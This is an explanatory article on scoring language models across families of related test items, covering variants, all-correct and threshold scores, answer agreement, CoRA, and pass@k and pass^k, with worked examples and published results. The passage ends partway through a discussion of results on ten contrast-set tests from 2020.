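# Scoring AI models on families of related test items

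## What is an item family, and why score it as a unit?

Family scoring gives an AI model a single score for each group of closely related test questions. In most AI tests, or benchmarks, a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) answers hundreds or thousands of separate questions, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the main result is the percentage right. In family scoring, the grader still marks each answer right or wrong, but the tester makes several controlled versions of each question and scores the model on the whole group.

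The extra work is useful because one right answer is weak evidence. A model can work the problem out, recall the question and answer from training, or follow a cue in the wording that happens to go with the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) lists such cues in well-known tests. In SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the examples where it does follow. In DROP, a test of reading combined with arithmetic, 2 is the most frequent answer to "How many" questions. A model that learns these patterns in training gets marks for using them, because the test questions come from the same source as the training questions and contain the same patterns.

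### One story problem in five versions

An *item* is one test question with one marked answer. For example, GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, includes this item: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How many dollars does she make a day? She has nine eggs left to sell, so the answer is 18.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, produced eight altered versions of this item, and eight of every other item in the GSM8K test set, with a language model drafting and people correcting. Each altered version is a *variant*, and the rule that produces it ("change the numbers", "add a useless sentence") is a *transformation*. The base item and its variants, treated as one unit, make an *item family*. Four of the Janet variants, with the base item, are enough to show the main types:

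| Version | Change to the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (base item) | $18 |
| 2 | Reworded, with the same facts | $18 |
| 3 | Useless sentence added: two eggs go to a parrot and a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| 4 | New numbers: 20 eggs, five eaten, six baked, $3 each | $27 |
| 5 | Asked in reverse: Janet makes $18 a day, so what does one egg cost? | $2 |

Other writers call much the same thing a contrast set, a bundle or simply a group.

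### What should happen to the answer

Rewording the story and adding the parrot are *answer-preserving changes*, meaning the correct answer stays the same. *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) uses both types to test whether a model follows the logic of a problem when it is told differently. A model that answers 18 to the base item and 14 to the parrot version has subtracted the parrot's two eggs but missed the neighbour's. These variants cannot catch a model that ignores the problem's details. One that had memorised "Janet's ducks, 18", for example, would get all three versions right.

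That requires an *answer-changing edit*, a small change that makes a different answer correct. If the question becomes how many eggs Janet sells, the story stays the same but the answer is now nine. Gardner and colleagues built tests mainly from edits of this kind. In one of them, a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs as showing two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face; changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. They distinguish these edits from adversarial examples, in which someone makes an irrelevant change to the input that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. An answer-changing edit instead exposes a model that fails to react to a relevant change.

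With new numbers, the answer must be recomputed, and it may or may not change. Janet's new answer is 27 only because the price rose to $3. Twenty eggs less five and six leaves nine, as before, so at the old price of $2 the correct answer would still have been 18, and a model reciting from memory would have passed.

The reversed question also needs a new answer, but the tester already has it, because it is a number from the original story. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure. Their program hides one number in a problem, supplies the old answer as a known fact, and has a language model rewrite the result as a natural question about the hidden number. A language model then tries to solve the new question, and the program keeps the question only if the model's answer matches the hidden number. In one of the failures they collected, the model being tested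 correctly derived −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and ended up with 20, the answer to the original problem. Only 2.9% of answers on the reversed versions of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, matched the original answer. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive.

Whether a reversed question belongs in the same family as a reworded one is debatable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that variants of a prompt measure the same thing, which means holding constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Rewording can meet that standard, but reversal probably does not, because working back from $18 to the price of an egg takes different reasoning. Reversal also doesn't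 make questions consistently harder or easier. In Zhao and colleagues' results, it lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's score from 75.0% to 60.5% on AgentCoMa, a test that mixes arithmetic with common sense, but raised Gemma3-12B's from 14.3% to 46.4% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. A family that includes a reversal can still support a claim that the model understands Janet's situation, but it is a poor basis for claiming that changes in wording don't affect the model.

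### Repeated attempts are something else

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Several responses to an identical prompt are called *repeated attempts*, and differences among them reflect only this randomness. A difference between two variants can also reflect the change in wording.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from the variation between repeated attempts. Four models answered 402 questions from three tests, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five attempts at each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to be split, with one right and one wrong, than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,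 answers were split in 6.6% of comparisons within the same wording and 17.2% of comparisons across wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It gets about 1% of those questions right, so nearly all its answers are wrong whatever the wording.

These models are small or ageing, and the gap may well be a different size for the best current models. Whatever the gap's size, someone who repeats one prompt many times will overestimate how reliable the model is for users who phrase things their own way, and underestimate what the model can do when the wording suits it.

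Turning the randomness down reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Brittlebench* (2026) assumes this variation is negligible when the model is set to be nearly deterministic, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, even with the model set to always choose its most probable next word, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

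### The table of results

Y(i,j) is 1 if the model answers variant j of family i correctly and 0 if it does not. Each family is a row and each variant is a column, with the base item in the first column. A model that correctly answers Janet's base item, the rewording and the new numbers but fails on the parrot and the reversal has the row 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the tester runs repeated attempts, each cell holds several results, written Y(i,j,k) for attempt k.

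*Mean accuracy*, the usual benchmark figure, is the share of ones in the whole table. The *all-correct family score* is the share of rows that contain only ones. Other scoring rules summarise the same table differently.

A column average measures accuracy under a particular transformation only if the column contains the same transformation for every family. In GSM-Plus, every family has a renumbered variant, so averaging that column gives the model's accuracy under renumbering. When experts write edits by hand to suit each item, the second edit of one item has nothing in common with the second edit of another, so the column average has no such meaning. The table also records only whether each answer is correct. A model that answers 14 to two versions of Janet's problem gets two zeros, as does a model that answers 14 and then 11. Measuring *answer agreement*, which is how often the model gives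 the same answer across answer-preserving variants, right or wrong, therefore requires keeping the answers as well as the marks.

The case for looking at rows is easiest to see with two models that tie on everything else. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, use a toy test of five pairs in which two models each get seven of the ten items right, but one completes more pairs than the other. One arrangement that fits is this:

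| Family | Model A, original | Model A, variant | Model B, original | Model B, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Of the five pairs, model A gets both items right in two and model B in three, yet both have a mean accuracy of 70%. Reporting originals and variants separately doesn't reveal the difference either, since both models get four of the five originals and three of the five variants right. Studies with altered items typically report scores this way, according to *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

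Real results show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.0% on both MATH-500 and its reversed version, but matching averages can hide changes on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues sorted the problems into those solved both ways, only forwards, only in reverse or not at all. They found that Qwen models lost some problems under reversal and gained others, and that the losses and gains partly cancelled.

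### Why a shortcut fails on a pair

Johnson and Marasović take their main example from HotpotQA, a test of factual questions. The question is which genus of plants has more individual species, Marsilea or Brabejum, and the correct answer is Marsilea. Replacing "more" with "less" changes the correct answer to Brabejum.

A model that always names Marsilea gets one of the two items right and fails the pair. The same holds for any other cue a model might follow. The small edit leaves the cue in place, so it still points to the same answer, but the correct answer has changed. A model that follows the cue must therefore get one of the two items wrong.

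Across a hundred such pairs, a model that answers both items in each pair with the same plant scores 50% on items and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% on items but about 25% on pairs, the chance level that Elazar and colleagues give for two-way questions scored in pairs. A model that gets both items right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half scores 50% on both measures. All three models have the same mean accuracy on items, though only the third has learned anything about plants.

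### Where the idea comes from

Linguists have long worked with minimal pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound and so show that English treats *p* and *b* as distinct. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to language models with 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so each pair is scored as a unit, with no partial credit.

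*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test of common sense built from twin sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small, and the choice of word determines whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The twins were a safeguard for the question writer. Each test taker would see only one sentence of a pair, so the pair was not scored as a unit. Building on earlier work that scored pairs, Elazar and colleagues later proposed giving the point only if a model gets both twins right. A program can still get some pairs right by matching words and ignoring the rest of the sentence. In an example that Levesque and colleagues rejected, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, and matching words is enough because only the women can be pregnant and only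 the pills can be carcinogenic.

Software engineers turned to families for a different reason, the lack of an answer key. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Nobody can easily check its answer, but if roads run both ways, swapping the start and the destination must not change the distance. If the program returns a different distance, it has a bug. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives the current terms. The tester derives "follow-up inputs" from "source inputs", and together they form a "metamorphic group".

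Chen and colleagues also show that a faulty program can give a correct answer. Their faulty search program, given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but it fails on the neighbouring entries 18 and 40 because it skips an element each time it moves to the upper half of the list. However, checking a relation between answers is a weaker test than checking them against a key, because a route-finder that returned zero for every journey would always pass the swap test.

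## Which scoring rules are in use, and how do they differ?

A finished test leaves the tester with a table of right and wrong marks, one row per family. Several rules turn that table into a single number, and the choice of rule can change which model looks best. Take three invented models and a test of five families. Each family has four variants: the original item and the same three answer-preserving changes. The models get this many variants right:

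| Model | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Family 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 of 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 of 20 |

Model A never misses an original item. Its three misses fall on the second variant in family 3, the third in family 4 and the fourth in family 5. Model B gives four different wrong answers in family 5. Model C repeats one answer throughout each family, and that answer is right in the first two families and wrong in the rest. The main rules give these scores:

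| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| All-correct | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| At least one correct | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Worst-condition accuracy | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| At least three of four correct | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Answer agreement, by pairs | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Answer agreement, by majority share | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| CoRA (accuracy adjusted for consistency) | 40% | 80% | 40% |

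### Mean, all and any

With N families and M variants in each,

mean accuracy = (1/NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Y(i,j)

This score is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen variant right, so it depends on which variants the tester included. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) used 26 versions of each question in MedQA, a set of five-option questions from US medical licensing exams. The versions shuffled the options, removed some, or swapped in "none of the above", and many had only two or three options. BioMistral, a small medical model, got 38% of the original questions right, 58% of all the versions, and 43% of the versions that kept five options.

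The all-correct family score takes the lowest mark in each family and averages those:

all-correct score = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ Y(i,j)

Since every mark is 0 or 1, the lowest mark in a row is 1 only if every mark in the row is 1. The rule has several names. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a test of maths questions with pictures, calls it "worst-case accuracy". *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate maths problems with randomised versions, calls it "effective accuracy". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models usually known as HELM, calls it "robustness".

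Replacing the minimum with the maximum gives the opposite extreme:

at-least-one-correct score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Y(i,j)

This score is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of the versions tried. Model A scores 100% because it solves at least one version of every problem.

Some testers also report how far the all-correct score falls below the mean. *UGMathBench* gives the gap between them, and Zou and colleagues divide the all-correct score by the mean. Model A has a gap of 45 points and a ratio of 47%. Models B and C both have a gap of zero and a ratio of 100%. *UGMathBench* treats a gap of zero as a sign of true and robust reasoning, but model C fails three families out of five. Both figures describe how a model's errors cluster, and they are easy to misread unless accuracy is reported too.

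### Two meanings of "worst case"

Worst-condition accuracy also uses a minimum, but takes it after averaging:

worst-condition accuracy = minⱼ (1/N) × Σᵢ Y(i,j)

For worst-condition accuracy, the tester computes accuracy over the whole test under each transformation and reports the lowest. Model A gets all five originals right and four out of five items under each of the other three transformations, so its worst-condition accuracy is 80%. Its all-correct score is only 40%, because the three misses are in three different families. If all three had been on reworded variants, accuracy under rewording would have been two out of five, and both scores would have been 40%.

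"Worst case" can mean the worst single wording for the whole test or the worst wording for each question separately. Zou and colleagues use the second meaning, while Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) use the first in *SCORE*. They ran each test under ten different prompts, and also with reordered answer options and different random seeds, and reported the mean, lowest and highest accuracy. The lowest accuracy can distinguish models whose highest accuracies are close. Across all their runs on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B ranged from 60.6% to 71.1% and Llama-3 70B from 68.8% to 72.4%, a gap of about eight points between the lowest results and about one point between the highest.

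A worst-condition score depends on which conditions are included. One of the ten prompts, which told the model to reply with a single letter, sharply cut accuracy for every model on two of the three tests. Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of the later analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. That choice is defensible, but a worst-condition score is meant to capture the effect of prompts like this one.

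The "conditions" can also be random draws. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of models that handle several kinds of input, applies up to three random versions of each type of damage to the inputs and reports the lowest accuracy alongside the mean. A large gap between the two would suggest that a lucky draw had inflated the headline accuracy. In the cases sampled, the gap was at most about two points.

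### Why these scores always come in the same order

On any complete table, the scores from lowest to highest are all-correct, worst-condition accuracy, mean accuracy and at-least-one-correct, though some may be equal.

If a model gets every item in a family right, it gets the reworded variant right too, so the share of all-correct families cannot exceed accuracy under rewording. The same is true of every other transformation, including the one that lowers accuracy most.

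Mean accuracy equals the average of the accuracies under each transformation, because every column of the table has the same number of entries. Worst-condition accuracy is the smallest of those accuracies, so it cannot exceed the mean.

Within a family, the share of variants a model answers correctly is never higher than the family's score under the at-least-one rule. If the model gets no variants right, both are zero. If it gets any right, the family scores one, and the share is at most one. The same is therefore true of the averages over families.

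The column accuracies also set a minimum for the all-correct score. Each miss can make at most one family fail, so the share of failed families cannot exceed the sum of the miss rates. Model A's miss rates are 0%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 60%, so its all-correct score must be at least 40%. Its score is exactly 40% because no two of its misses are in the same family. If a paper reports only those four column accuracies, readers can tell only that the all-correct score is between 40% and 80%.

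Accuracy on the original items can be higher than the mean, as it is for model A, or lower, as it was for BioMistral. If experts wrote the edits by hand, so that the columns have no common meaning, worst-condition accuracy no longer belongs in the ordering, but the other three scores still rank the same way.

### When answers earn marks on a scale

Many tasks have no simple right and wrong. A grader might give a summary 0.7, or score an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. The per-family minimum still works. In HELM the formula is

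(1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(i,j)

where m(i,j) is the quality score for variant j of family i. With right-or-wrong marks, it reduces to the all-correct score. The original item always counts as one of the variants there, so the result can never exceed the model's ordinary score.

Suppose a model's answers to three wordings of one question score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and its answers to three wordings of another score 0.6 each. The lowest scores are 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.45, while the mean of all six answers is 0.63. The 0.45 is the average quality of the model's worst answer to each question, not the share of questions it handled properly. To report that share, a tester would first have to set a pass mark. If every answer to a question must score at least 0.5, the first question fails and the second passes, giving 50%, but the failed answer would then count the same at 0.3 as at 0.

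In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took the minimum score over eleven wordings of each user request, the original and ten paraphrases that people had checked. Each answer's score was a GPT-4 model's estimate of the probability that the answer was better than the GPT-4 model's own. Llama-2-70B-chat, now a very old model, averaged 29.18% over all wordings, 9.38% when only the worst wording of each request was counted, and 54.86% when only the best was counted.

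The 9.38% doesn't come from any single wording, because the worst wording differs from request to request. It also varied between models. Even the three Llama models agreed on it for only about 2% of requests, so a user could hardly learn to avoid it. Chance will also lower the minimum of eleven scores somewhat, and this effect grows as more wordings are included.

### Requiring most variants, but not all

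Between "all" and "at least one" lies a whole range of thresholds. The tester chooses a minimum share t and counts the families that reach it:

threshold score = share of families in which at least a fraction t of the variants are right

Cavalin and colleagues call this Bare-Minimum-Consistency Accuracy, or BMCA. They calculate it at several thresholds, which shows how quickly a model's score falls as the demand rises. On their 26 versions of each MedQA question, two models compare like this:

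| Share of versions that must be right | GPT-4o | MedLlama3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 75% |
| 70% | 86% | 57% |
| 90% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 73% | 18% |

The models differ by 16 points at the loosest threshold and 55 at the strictest. MedLlama3 scores 75% under BMCA at 50%, but 73% under majority voting, a related rule that requires more than half the versions to be right. Questions with exactly 13 of the 26 versions right would account for the difference. In small families, different thresholds can be equivalent. With four variants, thresholds of 60% and 75% both require three correct answers.

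A threshold score can be higher or lower than mean accuracy. Model A has a mean of 85% but scores 100% when at least three of the four variants in a family must be right. Under the same rule, a model that got exactly two variants right in every family would have a mean of 50% and score zero.

### Answer agreement

The *consistency rate* in SCORE measures answer agreement by pairs. For each family, the tester lists every pair of answers and finds the share that match:

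pairwise agreement = (1/N) × Σᵢ (matching pairs in family i) ÷ (M(M − 1)/2)

Four variants make six pairs. In family 3, model A gives the same answer three times and a different one once, so three of the six pairs match and the family scores 50%. A scores 100% in the first two families and 50% in the other three, so it averages 70%. The formula printed in SCORE counts every pair twice, which would give 200% for perfect agreement. But the intended rate is clearly the percentage of pairs that match, because SCORE says a rate of 70% means 70% of the pairs match.

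Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, use the majority share instead. They put four answer options in all 24 possible orders, find the option that the model chooses most often, and divide its count by 24:

majority share = (1/N) × Σᵢ (count of the most common answer in family i) ÷ M

Under this rule, model A scores 75% in family 3 and 85% overall. Model B also scores 85%, although the pairwise rule puts it ten points ahead of A. This is because one answer that differs from the other three lowers a family's pairwise score from 100% to 50%, but its majority share only to 75%. The majority share also never falls to zero. Model B gives four different answers in family 5, but one of them still counts as the most common, so the family scores 25%.

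The share of questions that the model answers the same way every time is a separate measure from both figures. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 405B five times on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, changing only the random seed. About 83% of the pairs of answers to the same question matched, but all five answers matched on only 73% of the questions.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. After the options are reordered, "B" may refer to what used to be option D, so Zheng and colleagues compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. For maths, Nalbandyan and colleagues use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal.

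Agreement doesn't depend on the answer key, so a model can score well by repeating the same wrong answer. Model C has perfect agreement but is wrong 60% of the time. A model that answered "A" to every multiple-choice question would also have perfect agreement if the tester varied only the wording. Zou and colleagues found GPT-4o repeating an error on a question about whether a function with a V-shaped graph is differentiable at zero. The function is differentiable there unless the corner of the V is at zero. In eight further variants with the corner moved away from zero, GPT-4o still placed it at zero and got seven wrong.

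Nalbandyan and colleagues acknowledge that their rate doesn't measure correctness. They also argue that, when two models have similar accuracy, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. This has some merit, because a predictable error is easier to find and work around. But the argument applies only when the accuracies are similar, and readers can't tell from the rate alone whether they are. When the researchers reordered the answer options on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both had an agreement of 76%, though Llama-3.1 was 9.6 points more accurate. When they changed only the random seed, Qwen2-7B, the smallest model in the study, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice tests despite its low accuracy.

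Zheng and colleagues therefore report "consistent accuracy" alongside accuracy and agreement. They use the name for two different rules. When the model judges which of two texts is better, it must be right with the texts in either order, which is the all-correct rule. On four-option questions, only its most common answer must be right. This can happen even when fewer than half of its answers are correct, for example if the right option gets ten of 24 votes and two others get seven each.

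### Adjusting accuracy for consistency

Cavalin and colleagues combine accuracy and consistency into one number, *Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy* (CoRA). It starts with accuracy on the original items and marks it down for models that cannot keep it up across the variants:

consistency index = 1 − (accuracy on originals − all-correct score)

CoRA = accuracy on originals × consistency index

MedLlama3 gets 74% of the original MedQA questions and 18% of the families right. Its index is 1 − (0.74 − 0.18) = 0.44, and its CoRA score is 0.32. GPT-4o gets 85% of the questions and 73% of the families right, which gives it an index of 0.88 and a CoRA score of 0.74.

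A weakness of the index is that it stays high for models with few right answers, because it is based on a difference and their scores can't fall far. A model that got everything wrong would have a perfect index of 1. BioMistral gets 38% of the originals and 11% of the families right, for an index of 0.73, while BioMedical Llama3 gets 73% and 31%, for an index of 0.58. But BioMedical Llama3 is more consistent when measured by ratio. Its all-correct score is 42% of its original accuracy, compared with 29% for BioMistral.

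Multiplying by accuracy corrects for the worst of this, but a model can then score higher by missing an original item instead of a variant. Model A gets all five originals right and two families fully right, so its index is 0.4 and its CoRA score is 0.40. If it had missed the original in family 3 instead of the second variant, its mean accuracy and all-correct score would be unchanged and its accuracy on the originals would fall to 80%, but its CoRA score would rise to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

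In general, if the all-correct score stays fixed at b, CoRA is highest when accuracy on the originals is (1 + b)/2, and each further original the model gets right lowers it. For MedLlama3, that peak is at 59%, and the model's accuracy on the originals is already 74%. Reporting accuracy on the originals and the all-correct score separately avoids this problem and takes little extra space.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) weights each variant by how much of the original text it changed, so success on a heavily altered problem counts for more. This assumes that bigger changes make a problem harder, which may not be true. A long paragraph of harmless padding changes far more text than an added "not", but the "not" may make the problem harder.

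### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

The "any" and "all" rules have counterparts for repeated attempts at one task. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k succeed

Pass@k became popular for code, where a program can run tests on each attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for customer service, where a customer gets no benefit from success on some other attempt. It tests agents, which are models that act through software tools, on handling retail orders and flight bookings for a customer played by another language model. That model words its messages differently each time, so the repeated attempts include some of the wording variation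 that a family of variants would supply.

Nobody knows p, so the tester makes n attempts, counts c successes and estimates. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. For each task, the estimators that Yao and colleagues give are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the estimates of pass^k and pass@k are both averages over every possible choice of k attempts from the n. Suppose an agent makes four attempts and only the last fails. Three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. With k = 1, both formulas give the plain success rate c/n, where c is the number of successes.

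The shortcut (c/n)^k avoids computing combinations, but its estimates are too high on average. In the example, it gives 0.75², or about 56%. It is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once. Both formulas are in use. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, includes the shortcut under the name pass^k as well as an unbiased estimator. For a task with 16 successes in 20 attempts, the shortcut puts pass^5 at 33%, and the unbiased formula gives 28%.

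An unbiased estimate is right on average over many tasks or reruns, but it can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. With ten attempts and k = 8, the estimate can only be 0% (seven or fewer successes), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten).

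The order of calculation also affects the score. Milletarì and Kundu calculate the estimate for each task and then average over tasks. If an agent always succeeds at one task and always fails at another, its pass^2 is 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. Pooling the attempts first would give a success rate of 50%, which squared is 25%.

The estimators also assume that the order of the attempts makes no difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that this is reasonable only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. For example, if an agent cancels an order on its first attempt, the order will already be cancelled on the second unless the tester resets the database.

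Thresholds and graded minima carry over as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, define G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a share t of k attempts succeed. For each number of successes j from tk (rounded up) to k, the tester takes the proportion of k-attempt selections that contain exactly j successes, and adds these up:

G-Pass@k ≈ Σⱼ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

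One rule requires at least a fraction t of k attempts at a problem to succeed. At t = 1 this is pass^k, and as t approaches zero it becomes pass@k. In a test on competition maths, with 48 attempts at each problem and k set to 16, DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% at t = 0.5 and 69.5% at t = 1, while QwQ-32B-Preview scored 74.9% and 40.1%. Both models are long superseded, but raising the threshold widened the gap between them from 8.7 points to 29.4. For graded answers, *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) uses worst@k, the lowest score among k responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

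The pass^k formula can also help with families of different sizes. Getting every variant right is harder in a family of ten than in a family of two, so all-correct scores from the two designs aren't comparable. If a model gets c of a family's M variants right, C(c,k)/C(M,k) is the chance that k variants picked at random from that family are all right, and a tester can use the same k for every family. For model A with k = 2, the families score 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% and 50%, an average of 70%. Using the same k adjusts for family size, but not for differences in difficulty between one test's variants and another's.

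### Matching the rule to the use

Mean accuracy suits a service whose users each ask once, in their own words, provided that the variants resemble what those users write. A company that puts the same prompt in front of every question may have chosen a bad one, and worst-condition accuracy measures how poorly the model could perform in that case. The company can also test several prompts and keep the best, which the all-correct score doesn't take into account.

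The all-correct score suits the claim that a model can solve a problem however it is worded, without relying on a cue in the wording. It is also the score most sensitive to the tester's mistakes, because one wrong entry in the answer key can make a family impossible to pass. A threshold slightly below 100% allows for such mistakes, but it also lets a model pass despite some real failures.

At-least-one-correct and pass@k are useful when something other than the model can identify the good answer, such as software tests for code. Without such a check, the user of model A has four answers to family 3 and can't tell which to discard. The same rules suit a safety tester checking whether any phrasing will get dangerous instructions from a model, since an attacker needs only one that works. Pass^k suits jobs where every failure matters. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at rebooking a flight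 completes eight such requests in a row only 43% of the time.

Scoring agreement doesn't require an answer key, so it works on questions that nobody has answered yet, as the swap test for route-finders does. Where an answer key exists, agreement should supplement accuracy.

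## What do AI models score when every variant must be right?

Scores usually fall, sometimes steeply, when a model must get every variant right. On seven of ten tests from 2020, a leading model of the time got fewer than half of the families fully right. In November 2026, on a test of deliberately easy questions, the best model scored 92.4% under a rule that also requires success on repeated attempts. The tests are too different for these figures to measure progress, but each gives an idea of how often a model with a good average can still miss a variant.

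### Ten tests from 2020

The 2020 figures come from Gardner and colleagues, who edited items from ten existing tests of language understanding. Researchers who knew each test well, in most cases its original authors, made the edits by hand, usually to change the correct answer. In one film review, for example, they changed the description of the director's efforts from "add up to so very little" to "come to fruition", which changed the correct label from negative to positive. For most tests, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits.

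The editors made their changes without checking which ones fooled a model. A test made of edits that fool one model would partly measure that model's quirks.

For each test, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the best of its day, trained it on that test's training questions, and scored it on the original items and on the edited ones. They also calculated the all-correct family score, which they call contrast consistency.

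| Test | Task | Average items per family | Original items | Edited items | All-correct families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 2 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 2.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 2 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
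| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading combined with arithmetic | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a passage refer to? | 2.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 2 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often do things happen? | 2 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

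Gardner and colleagues point out that the rows aren't comparable with one another. The families differ in size, so the 59.0% on BoolQ, which has nearly six items per family, is more impressive than it looks. The marking differs too. On DROP and Quoref, the scores for original and edited items include partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, so some of DROP's fall from 79.9 to 39.0 may come from stricter marking.

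The IMDb row does not have this problem, and it suggests how the model, BERT, was failing. BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs it failed, so very few pairs can have contained two misses. In nearly every failed pair, BERT got one review right and the other wrong. Since the two reviews have opposite labels, it must have predicted the same label for both.

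The same thing happened on a larger scale in the grammar test, UD English. In one of its sentences, "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs, less than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. A score below chance suggests that the parser had a fixed preference for one of the two words. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that it could almost never change its choice based on the phrase's content. A similar parser scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar, but Gardner and colleagues doubt that such a test would have exposed the problem, because any particular combination of words like "demanded talks with" is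 rare.

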